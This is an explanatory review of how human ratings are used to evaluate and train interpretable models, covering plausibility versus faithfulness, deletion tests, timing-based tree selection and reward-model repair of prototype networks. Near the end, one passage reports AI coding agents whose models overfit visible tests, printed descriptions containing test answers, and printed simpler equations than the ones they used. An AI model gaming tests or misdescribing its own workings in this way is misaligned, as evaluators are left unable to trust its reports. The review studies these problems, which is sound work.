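# Human judgements of interpretability as a standard for evaluating model explanations

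## What people judge when they rate an explanation

AI models such as image classifiers and chatbots compute their outputs in millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly off those steps. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, try to provide explanations. An explanation is anything they show a person to convey why a model gave an output or what a part of the model represents, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a paragraph of text. A doctor might use one to decide whether to rely on a model's diagnosis, and a developer might use one to find out why a model keeps making the same mistake.

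Explanations can be bad, so somebody has to check them, and since they are meant for people, the obvious check is to ask people. An interpretability rating is a person's stated judgement of how clear, sensible or convincing an explanation or an internal part of a model is. Some researchers also use these ratings to choose between models or to train them. Whether this is wise depends on when a good rating shows that an explanation is good, which is hard to determine.

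### The main kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its importance to the output, and usually appears as a heatmap, with stronger colour for higher scores. An *attention map* shows a model's attention weights, which are numbers that sum to one and set how much each input position contributes to a weighted average inside the model. A *surrogate model* is a simple model that researchers fit to imitate a complex one, usually only near a single input. A *prototype* is a stored example, such as a patch of a training photograph, that the model compares with a new input. A *described feature* is a unit or direction inside the model that responds to some pattern in the input, together with a label for the pattern or examples of it. A *written reason* is a justification of the output in ordinary language, often from the model itself.

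### Plausibility and faithfulness

In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. By accident, the negative reviews in its training data all use full stops and the positive ones all use exclamation marks, and the classifier learns only the punctuation. It gives a 95% probability of "negative" to any review with a full stop, 5% to a review whose only punctuation is exclamation marks, and 50% to a review with no punctuation. Given the review "The plot was terrible.", it outputs "negative", which happens to be right. Two heatmaps are offered as explanations, one highlighting only the word "terrible" and the other only the full stop.

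Most people would prefer the heatmap on "terrible", even though it misrepresents the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The heatmap on "terrible" is plausible but unfaithful, and the opposite is true of the heatmap on the full stop. Jacovi and Goldberg object to any evaluation that mixes the two properties.

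Other writers make much the same distinction, sometimes in different words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, prefer "persuasibility", which they define as usefulness to users but also treat as a measure of satisfaction or comprehensibility. Usefulness, satisfaction and comprehensibility are different things, as the film reviews will show, so it helps to check what question the raters answered before trusting the name of a score.

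An explanation's plausibility is also relative to the group judging it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. On subjective questions, even equally qualified people explain the same decision differently.

Researchers can test faithfulness without raters. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two deletion tests. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's probability for its original output falls when researchers delete the highlighted words, and a larger fall is better. Deleting "terrible" leaves the full stop in place, so the probability stays at 95%, a fall of 0. Deleting the full stop lowers the probability to 50%, a fall of 0.45. *Sufficiency*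 is how much the probability falls when researchers keep only the highlighted words, and a smaller fall is better. The fall is 0.45 for "terrible" alone and 0 for the full stop alone, so both tests favour highlighting the full stop.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not always agree. Suppose the review is "Terrible. Avoid." and the heatmap marks only the first full stop. That full stop is sufficient for the output, yet deleting it changes nothing because the second one is still there. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that anyone who chooses a measure has to justify it for the setting in which it is used. Faithfulness depends on how the explanation relates to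 the model, not on raters' taste, but there is more than one defensible way to measure it.

The classifier is plausible. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that film-review classifiers learn to ignore most of the text once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". They then created such shortcuts deliberately by inserting made-up tokens into some training texts and making those tokens determine the label. On test texts where only the tokens indicated the label, the resulting models scored above 99%, while models without that training scored 50%. Because the researchers knew which tokens the models relied on, they could count how often each heatmap method ranked them at the top, and some of the most popular configurations did badly. On one ordinary review, they compared four common methods, of which one gave the word "eastwood" the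 highest score, two gave it the lowest and one gave it a middling score. Someone could easily prefer one of those four heatmaps, but couldn't tell from the heatmaps alone which was closest to the model.

### Prediction, usefulness and trust

Three further notions sit close enough to plausibility and faithfulness that people often run them together.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes forward simulation as a test in which a person is given an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, regardless of what the correct output would be. Someone shown the heatmap on "terrible" will predict "negative" for the new review "A terrible film!", but the classifier outputs "positive". Someone shown the heatmap on the full stop has at least a chance of predicting this correctly, though they may not work out the rule from a single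 heatmap.

The result of a forward simulation test depends on which reviews the experimenter chooses. If they resemble the training data, every review that contains "terrible" also contains a full stop, and people will predict the model's output almost perfectly with either heatmap or with none. Only reviews that contain the word or the full stop, but not both, can distinguish the two explanations. A perfectly faithful explanation can also fail the test if people cannot understand it. Forward simulation therefore measures whether people learned something true about the model, but only on the chosen inputs.

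An explanation is useful, or has utility, if it helps a person reach a goal, such as making more accurate decisions (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Usefulness therefore depends on the goal. A developer who wants to repair the classifier needs to see the full stop highlighted. A moderator who only wants to know whether this one review is negative may work faster with "terrible" highlighted, since that word settles the matter regardless of what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme system, whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these heatmaps than without them, but would learn nothing true about how the model works.

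People also judge trust. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. The heatmap on "terrible" would probably raise both kinds of trust. Trusting the prediction does no harm here, because the review is negative, but trusting the model would be a mistake.

The paper that introduced LIME gives a real case in which an explanation rightly lowered trust. LIME is a surrogate method that removes random words from a text, records the model's output each time and fits a small linear model to the results. The paper applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those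 belonged to the atheism class. These words are an absurd reason to classify a text as being about atheism, so a rater asked whether the explanation made sense would mark it down. Yet the explanation exposed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. A low rating may therefore reflect a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how closely they match real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In the film-review case, the site's own moderators would look for misfiled reviews, and evaluators would count how many they catch with each heatmap. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another human writes the explanation.

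Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Its tasks include forward simulation; forced choice, in which a person sees two explanations and picks the better one; and counterfactual simulation, in which a person says what would have to change in the input to get a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people need. The film reviews show why those experiments matter. A natural proxy for heatmaps is how few tokens they mark, on the theory that short explanations are easier to take in. Both heatmaps mark one token, so this proxy gives them the same score.

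Most interpretability ratings belong to the middle level. Using them to support a claim about real users or about the model requires additional evidence.

### Five things to ask of people

In studies that involve people, the results depend heavily on the task they were given. The last column below gives the likely winner in the film-review case.

| Kind of judgement | What the person does | Heatmap that does better |
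|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | Says how sensible or clear the explanation is, for example from 1 to 5 | "terrible" |
| Choice | Picks the better of two explanations | "terrible" |
| Human highlights | Marks the words that justify the correct answer, without seeing any explanation | "terrible" |
| Response time | Answers a question with the explanation in view, against the clock | Probably "terrible", which needs no second thought |
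| Success on a test | Predicts the model's output for a new review | The full stop, if word and punctuation pull apart in the new reviews |

Human highlights look more objective than the other judgements. DeYoung and colleagues collected datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence for each label, and scored a model's explanation by its overlap with those marks. One of their scores divides the number of words in both selections by the number in either, and counts anything above 0.5 as a match. If the annotator marked "plot was terrible", the heatmap on "terrible" scores 1/3, which is not a match. Another score, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single words, gives it 0.5. A heatmap on the full stop scores zero on both. The annotators never saw the classifier, so their marks can only record why a person would call the review negative. DeYoung and colleagues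 acknowledge this and class the overlap as a measure of plausibility.

Simple ratings and choices are common even in papers that include a human study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that had tested their method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search could only catch papers whose title or abstract mentioned such a study. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had done so. In many of the 128, people answered little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or chose between the new method and a plainly worse rival, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

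Three of these measures agreed only partly when Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) took them on the same explanations in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online, of whom about 370 passed the practice questions. Participants saw sets of if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, answered questions with the rules in front of them, then rated the rules from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard). Longer rules and newly defined concepts slowed people down, new concepts by as much as 20 seconds. The ratings largely followed the response times, but accuracy showed no clear trend.

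People's ratings did track effort, but there are limits to what we can conclude from this. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty may have shown up in their response times. Working faster also raised their hourly pay, which could have influenced their ratings. More importantly, the researchers wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from a trained model, so the study could not test whether the ratings tracked faithfulness.

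### Agreement between raters

Researchers who collect ratings usually report how far the raters agree, and the usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 heatmaps "sensible" or "not sensible". They agree on 80, calling 45 sensible and 35 not sensible. Overall, the first rater called 60 sensible and the second called 50. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "sensible" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and on "not sensible" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for a total of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

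When most ratings fall in one category, correcting for chance can make kappa low even though the raters usually agree. If the two raters each call 90 of the 100 heatmaps sensible but never reject the same one, they still agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa drops to −0.11. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) lists this sensitivity to lopsided categories among the statistic's main limitations. For ordered scales such as 1 to 5, it recommends a weighted kappa, because unweighted kappa penalises a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5.

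For the highlights on real film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71, which is customarily labelled "substantial". This probably overstates agreement a little, because it compares each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator's own marks. But people do broadly agree about which words make a review negative, and they would agree about the invented review too. Two raters who both approve of every heatmap that highlights words like "terrible" and both reject every heatmap that highlights a full stop would reach a kappa of 1, and they would be wrong about the classifier every time. Their agreement comes from a shared knowledge of English and film reviews that they had before they saw a model.

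## Choosing a model by how quickly people can follow it

People's ratings of an explanation draw on what they already believe about its subject, so a researcher may prefer to watch what people do with the explanation rather than ask what they think of it. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, an early attempt to include people in the optimisation itself. They timed people working out a model's output by hand and used the times to choose which model to keep.

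The models were mostly decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the input, such as whether a person is over 40, answered one at a time to reach an output. Researchers who want readable trees usually minimise a proxy such as the number of nodes (the boxes in the flowchart). Lage and colleagues did not trust any single proxy to work everywhere, and they cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees.

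### The objective

They wrote the problem in Bayesian form. Given data X and a family of models, find the model M that maximises

p(X|M) × p(M)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the model fits the data. The second, the prior, represents a preference for some models over others, independent of the data. Statisticians often use a prior that favours models with few non-zero weights, but here the prior favours models that people can follow quickly.

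The likelihood depends only on accuracy. It is the same for every model above a chosen accuracy threshold, and below the threshold it falls as accuracy falls. In practice the researchers discarded every model below the threshold and chose the one people could follow fastest from the rest, which all had the same likelihood. This suits a user who only needs a model to be good enough, but it can sacrifice a lot of accuracy. On a dataset for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, decision trees could reach 100% accuracy on the validation data, but the threshold was 95%, which allows a tree that misjudges one mushroom in twenty.

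The prior rests on a human-interpretability score for each input x:

HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M)

Mean-RT is the average time people take to predict the model's output for x while looking at the tree, and max-RT is a cap set high enough to exclude only outliers. The score for x is max-RT minus mean-RT, or 0 if the average exceeds the cap. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average score over all inputs, which the researchers estimated from a small sample. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds and people average 15, 20 and 25 seconds on three inputs. The scores are 45, 40 and 35, so the estimated average score for the tree is 40.

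This formula doesn't account for whether people answer correctly, so a tree that they quickly misread would score well. Participants in the main experiments got over 85% of answers right, so this probably had little effect on those results, but anyone reusing the score would have to check their own participants' accuracy.

### The search

Computing a model's accuracy takes much less time and effort than timing people, so the procedure does it first. For each of three simpler datasets, the researchers trained 500 accurate trees, varying settings such as the maximum depth to make the trees differ. For a harder dataset, where the task was to predict the type of forest on a piece of land, they trained 250 neural networks.

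They then used a Gaussian process to choose which model to test on people. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a quantity for an untested item from the tested items that resemble it, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Two trees count as similar here if they give similar importance to the same features. The next model to test is the one with the lowest value of

predicted time − κ × uncertainty

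where κ sets how much the search values uncertainty. The researchers found that κ = 1 worked well.

Suppose the method predicts that people will need 22 ± 3 seconds for one tree and 25 ± 8 seconds for another. The lower bounds are 19 and 17 seconds, so people get the second tree, which has a worse predicted time but a greater chance of being very fast. If they need 30 seconds for it, the predictions for similar trees go up, and the first tree becomes a better candidate. If they need only 16, the second tree is the fastest so far, and similar trees become more promising. The researchers ran ten such rounds.

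### Proxy measures that disagree

Before timing anyone, Lage and colleagues ran simulations with four proxies in place of people: the number of nodes, the number of features used anywhere in the tree, the average path length (how many questions an input passes through) and the average number of different features on a path. They treated one proxy as the truth, found the best model by that measure, and checked where it ranked by another proxy, which was sometimes far down the list.

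Choosing the tree with the fewest nodes can give a different result from choosing the one with the fewest features. For example, a tree that splits on age seven times, with a different cut-off each time, uses only one feature but has more nodes than a tree that splits once each on age, education and working hours.

In another simulation, the right proxy computed on a few inputs could beat the wrong proxy computed on a thousand. The researchers concluded that a noisy measurement of what people need may be more useful than an exact measurement of something else, so it may be worthwhile to time people on a handful of inputs. However, the only noise in this simulation came from the choice of inputs. Real people also differ from one another, and these differences turned out to be the bigger problem.

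### Results with people

The researchers had hoped to use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In a pilot, 33 people answered questions about one tree and 24 answered questions about another with longer paths. The mean time was 31.6 seconds for the first tree and 30.9 for the second, with standard errors of about 3.0 and 2.3, so the difference was well within the margin of error. The median was lower for the first tree, at 26.9 seconds compared with 30.3. Each tree needed a new group of workers, and times varied too much between workers to reveal any difference between the trees. A full run with groups of this size would have cost around $1,000.

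They recruited machine-learning graduate students and postdocs instead, nine for the mushroom data and seven for census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. The same people answered eight questions about each tree, so differences in their reading speed distorted the comparison less. Over the ten rounds, response times fell to about the level of the trees that scored best on the proxies. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data and one with few features for the census data, although it had no access to the node or feature counts.

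Lage and colleagues think this suggests that different kinds of simplicity matter for different datasets. That may be right, but the evidence is limited. They ran the search with people once per dataset, and none of the differences in response time was statistically significant. To check whether practice explained the falling response times, they had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person got only about 2 seconds faster. The subjects were also unusually comfortable with decision trees, and Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model.

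### What the clock measures

Response time has an advantage over ratings because it measures what people do rather than what they think of a model. But it can favour a tree that raters would probably call absurd. Suppose the film-review classifier that relies on punctuation were a tree with a single question, "Is there a full stop?" People would follow it faster than almost any other tree and predict its output correctly. The explanation would also be faithful, since the tree they read is the model.

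Response time measures only how easily people can trace one input at a time. Someone can follow a path through six nodes of a decision tree without learning what the tree does with other inputs, and noticing that the rule is a bad one doesn't improve the score.

The situation is worse for a neural network, because nobody can trace its arithmetic by hand. The proposal is to fit a surrogate tree around each input, much as LIME fits a linear model. The procedure samples 10,000 nearby inputs, records the network's outputs and returns the simplest tree that agrees with the network on at least 90% of a held-back share of them. People would then predict the tree's output, not the network's. Their time would count in the same way even though they could follow the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network on up to one nearby input in ten.

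Where the network gives nearly all the nearby inputs the same output, the procedure fits no tree and gives the maximum score. A network can therefore score well on inputs where there is no tree for anyone to follow. The score does indicate that small trees can imitate the network locally, but it measures how easy the surrogate trees are to follow, not the network itself. Lage and colleagues never timed people on these surrogates, and their runs with neural networks used only simulated proxy scores.

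### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two controlled studies from the same research group tested which properties of an explanation slow people down. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 452 who met their criteria. In this first version of the alien experiment, participants had only one task, checking whether a recommended meal or medicine fitted the rules and some observations about the alien. Ratings ran from 1 to 10. The estimated effects are listed below, food version first and medical version second.

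| Change to the rules | Change in response time (seconds) | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | −0.17 / −0.19 |
| One more newly defined concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | −0.21 / −0.02 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +2.4 / +2.1 | −0.18 / −0.15 |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named | −15.3 / −11.8 | +0.30 / +0.37 |

People were mostly less satisfied when they took longer to answer, but the two didn't change in fixed proportion. Repeating a term lowered satisfaction about as much as adding a line, but slowed people down less. In the medical version, each new concept added almost 5 seconds without changing the satisfaction rating. Accuracy changed little. The two clearest effects were in the medical version, where longer rules made people slightly less accurate and new concepts made them slightly more accurate, perhaps because new concepts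 forced them to concentrate.

The last row of the table shows that people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a condition each time than when one rule named it and later rules used the name. For example, a rule about the aliens might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later rules would refer only to "windy". The result surprised the researchers, who had expected names to help. People also seemed to prefer having the condition spelled out, although the difference in ratings was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

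One possible reason is that readers have to look at two lines instead of one when a concept is named. Another is that every question featured a new alien with new rules, so nobody could use a definition twice. For a doctor who reads the same model's rules every day, learning a name might save effort overall, and a short experiment would miss this.

Lage and colleagues extended the design in 2019 to compare three tasks: predicting the recommendation, verifying it, and judging whether a change to the observations would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good. The same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three, which gives mild support to the 2018 search's use of the prediction task alone. Repeated terms had no significant effect on response time, even though designers of rule-based models had worked to avoid overlap between rules.

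Although the researchers asked people to judge the explanation, the ratings in this study also depended heavily on the task. In the experiment on length, people rated explanations one point harder to use, on the five-point scale, after a question about a changed observation than after a prediction question. Increasing the rules from two lines to ten changed the ratings by only about 0.4 points.

### Learning concepts from accept-or-reject feedback

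Timing is also of little use when the inputs are hard to read. Hospital records contain thousands of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, while clinicians think in terms of conditions such as anxiety. A short tree over raw codes may be quick to trace but still mean very little to them. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, proposed building clinicians' concepts into the model, and went back to asking people for their opinions.

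Their model has two stages. Each concept is a list of codes, and the concept is present if a patient's record contains at least one code on the list. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, then predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. To build the lists:

1. The user names the concepts and gives one code for each, such as generalised anxiety disorder for "anxiety".
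2. The algorithm works out how much each remaining code would improve the model's accuracy if it joined the list, and keeps the top 5%.
3. From these it proposes the code that the user is most likely to accept, judging by their earlier answers about codes that occur in the same records.
4. If the user accepts, the code joins the list and the algorithm refits the regression. If the user rejects it, the list stays as it was.

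A user might reject "other insomnia" as a sign of anxiety even if including it would improve the predictions. The method treats this judgement of plausibility as a constraint on the model, whereas choosing a plausible heatmap for a finished model leaves the model unchanged. Once the user has rejected a code, the model doesn't use it for that concept, so the lists stay faithful whatever the user prefers, but rejecting a useful code makes the predictions less accurate.

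Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on restaurant reviews and on records of patients with depression. For the patients, the task was to predict whether they would receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of a first antidepressant. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones on 71% of cases in the restaurant data and 78% in the patient data, compared with 61% and 65% for the best rival methods. The final predictions were 78% accurate on the restaurant data and 61% on the patient data, while a random forest, which averages many trees and is hard to read, reached 94% and 67%.

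The user in these tests was a program that accepted any feature on a list of correct features for each concept. The first author wrote the lists, with advice from a psychiatrist for the patient data, and the same lists served as the standard for scoring the learned concepts. So the experiment shows that the algorithm can efficiently recover a definition from someone who has a complete one in mind and applies it without error. Real users may lack a complete definition or make mistakes. Lage and Doshi-Velez say that they did not test the method extensively with people, and that a user might accept a pairing that seems right but makes the concept worse.

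### What followed

Later researchers still searched for models under human guidance, but mostly stopped timing people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey with right and wrong answers, in which people worked out the output of mathematical formulas and answered questions about what would happen if one variable changed. A simple equation fitted to the answers of 334 people then predicted how interpretable any new formula would be, so an automated search could use it without further surveys.

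In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) had 61 engineering students choose between formulas instead of answering questions about them. While a search for accurate formulas ran, each student repeatedly clicked on the more interpretable of two candidates. The clicks trained a small neural network that steered the search, in effect a personal reward model (a model trained to predict human judgements). Afterwards the students compared the results with equally accurate formulas from other searches, without knowing which were which. Among the more complex formulas for house prices, they preferred their own to those from a search that minimised size, by a margin of about 20%. For credit risk, they preferred those from the size-minimising search by about 7%. Among simpler formulas, the search method made little difference.

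Virgolin and colleagues call the overall preference marginal. They did not tell the students what the variables meant, so the students could only judge how the algebra looked. The interface also showed each formula's size next to it, which may have led the students to judge by size, the proxy the method was meant to improve on.

The other half of the 2018 design, collecting accurate models first and letting people choose among them, has lasted better. Researchers now call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that showing users such sets addresses the problem of how to incorporate human interaction, possibly the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning.

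*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people benefit from a model chosen for them individually. It used 92 versions of a model that predicts demand for rental bikes. All had similar accuracy, but they differed in how many features they used and how detailed their charts were. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm chose a version for each person in one group based on their feedback. People in that group ended up with many different versions, but they drew no significantly better insights from their models than the control group did, and did not perceive them as significantly more interpretable.

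The most recent work, *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model instead of people to judge interpretability. AI coding agents wrote new kinds of prediction model, and each was scored by whether a language model could answer questions about its behaviour from a printed description. The prediction models are also meant to be read by AI agents, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the score measures interpretability for humans. The coding agents developed their models against 43 tests, and another 157 were kept hidden from them. Some models did well on the 43 but much worse on the hidden tests, and their printed descriptions often contained the answers to the tests. Even some of the better models printed a simpler equation than the one they used to make predictions, so their descriptions differed from the actual model, as a surrogate does.

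A language model may also get the answers right without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. A language model that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. The language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the class names, apparently because they often made the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed the scores little. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1", the explanation that scored best was one that just revealed the hidden name.

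## Training image models on predicted human ratings

Lage and colleagues had to time people on every model they tested, so their search with people could consider only a few. A reward model, like the one trained on the students' clicks in ML-PIE, avoids this problem because people rate some explanations once, and the model then predicts ratings for any number of candidates. Researchers in image recognition have used the same idea to alter classifiers with thousands of parts and to choose or generate heatmaps.

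### How a prototype network classifies a photograph

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored patches of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a well-known one, ProtoPNet, and tested it on car models and on photographs of 200 bird species. It works as follows for the birds:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that encodes part of the photograph.
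2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. With ten prototypes per species, this leaves 2,000 scores. The network computes a weighted sum of them for each species and outputs the species with the highest sum.

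In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Training rewards correct classification, pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes cells away from the prototypes of other species. The researchers then replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its species, so they can show users a real patch ("this looks like that").

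Chen and colleagues say that the network's reasoning is qualitatively similar to how ornithologists explain their identifications. They also point out that the network computes its output from the similarity scores, whereas researchers usually compute heatmaps after the output. The second point is correct, but people may still not understand what the scores respond to.

### Why some patches make no sense to people

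This training does not require a prototype to be recognisable. If a species is usually photographed over water, a patch of water helps to identify it. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) describes two common faults. Spurious prototypes match the background, and inconsistent ones match different things in different photographs, such as a head in one and a wing in another.

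People struggle even with classes that, unlike bird species, need no expert knowledge. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes entirely useful for identifying such a class, and only 20% of those from ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

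The display can also mislead people. ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the matching area. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case where the match is on the background but the rectangle includes part of the foreground. Someone who sees the rectangle may wrongly believe they understand the decision.

Even a patch that looks sensible may match a prototype for reasons people cannot see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach by altering photographs too slightly for people to notice. The network still classified the birds correctly. In a second experiment, they trained ProtoPNet after compressing the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. Compressed test photographs of those species matched the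 prototypes strongly, but the scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to people. The network was relying on traces of compression that its explanation did not reveal, since it showed only a patch of the bird.

The first experiment required deliberate tampering, but the situation in the second could arise by accident whenever training images come from different sources. The second experiment is the visual counterpart of the film-review classifier, with the bird's head corresponding to "terrible" and the compression to the full stop.

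### Reward reweighing, reselection and retraining

Li and colleagues' method, R3, repairs a ProtoPNet after its initial training. They first collected ratings on Mechanical Turk for 700 pairs of a bird photograph and a prototype. Six workers rated each pair from 1 to 5, looking at the photograph overlaid with a heatmap of where it matched the prototype. Under the rubric, workers started from how much the highlighted area overlapped with the bird, and could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. The rubric probably made the ratings more consistent, but it also turned them largely into estimates of overlap.

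The researchers used 500 of the averaged ratings to train the reward model and kept 200 for testing. They converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a heatmap with an average of 4.2 beats one with 2.8, and dropped pairs less than half a point apart. The reward model takes a photograph and a heatmap and outputs a reward r between 0 and 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to relate scores to choices, the probability that people prefer A to B is

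P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 give a probability of 0.62. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

The reward model picked the higher-rated heatmap in 90% of about 14,000 test comparisons. That is a good result from 500 ratings, although the test was easier because it left out pairs with similar ratings. The 49,000 training comparisons were built from those 500 ratings and contain no more information than they do. With 100 ratings, accuracy was 69.5%.

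R3 then changes the network in three steps.

**Reweighing** moves a prototype towards cells that earn a high reward. For each prototype with a low average reward, it maximises the sum, over all training photographs of the species, of

r / (100 × d² + 1)

where d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the nearest cell in that photograph. Suppose there are two photographs, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and d² is 0.01 for both. The sum is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. If the prototype moves onto the first cell and d² for the second grows to 0.02, the sum becomes 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97, holding the rewards fixed. But a prototype that matches the background has only background cells nearby, all with low rewards, so this step hardly improves it.

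**Reselection** replaces those prototypes and duplicates. It tests random patches from photographs of the same species until it finds one whose average reward exceeds a threshold. In the version built on ResNet-34, a standard image network, reselection replaced 349 of the 2,000 prototypes and reweighing adjusted 702.

**Retraining** repeats the original training, which takes no account of the reward, so that the rest of the network adapts to the new prototypes.

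| Measure | Original | After reweighing and reselection | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ResNet-50 version | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, DenseNet-161 version | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy, six versions combined | 82.9% | 70.5% | 84.4% |
| Average predicted reward | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Activation precision | 73.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Accuracy fell steeply after the first two steps and recovered with retraining. Five of the six versions ended 0.8 to 2 points above where they started. Li and colleagues conclude that once a network stops relying on spurious features, accuracy and interpretability improve together. But they don't report giving an unaltered network the same extra training, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

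### Who checked the new prototypes

No new human judges rated the repaired network. The main evidence that its explanations improved is the average reward, which comes from the same model used to select the prototypes. Since reselection only accepts patches with a high predicted reward, the average was almost certain to rise, whatever people would have thought of the new patches. The 90% accuracy doesn't show that the explanations improved either, because it describes explanations from before the repair.

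Activation precision is better evidence because it doesn't involve the reward model. It measures how much of a prototype's strongest activation falls within the bird's outline, and its increase shows that the heatmaps moved onto the birds. But the raters had been told to start from overlap, so this mainly confirms that R3 improved the explanations by the rubric's own standard. Where outlines exist, one could optimise overlap without raters. The car photographs lacked suitable outlines, so the only measure of explanation quality for them was the reward, which rose from 0.72 to 0.86.

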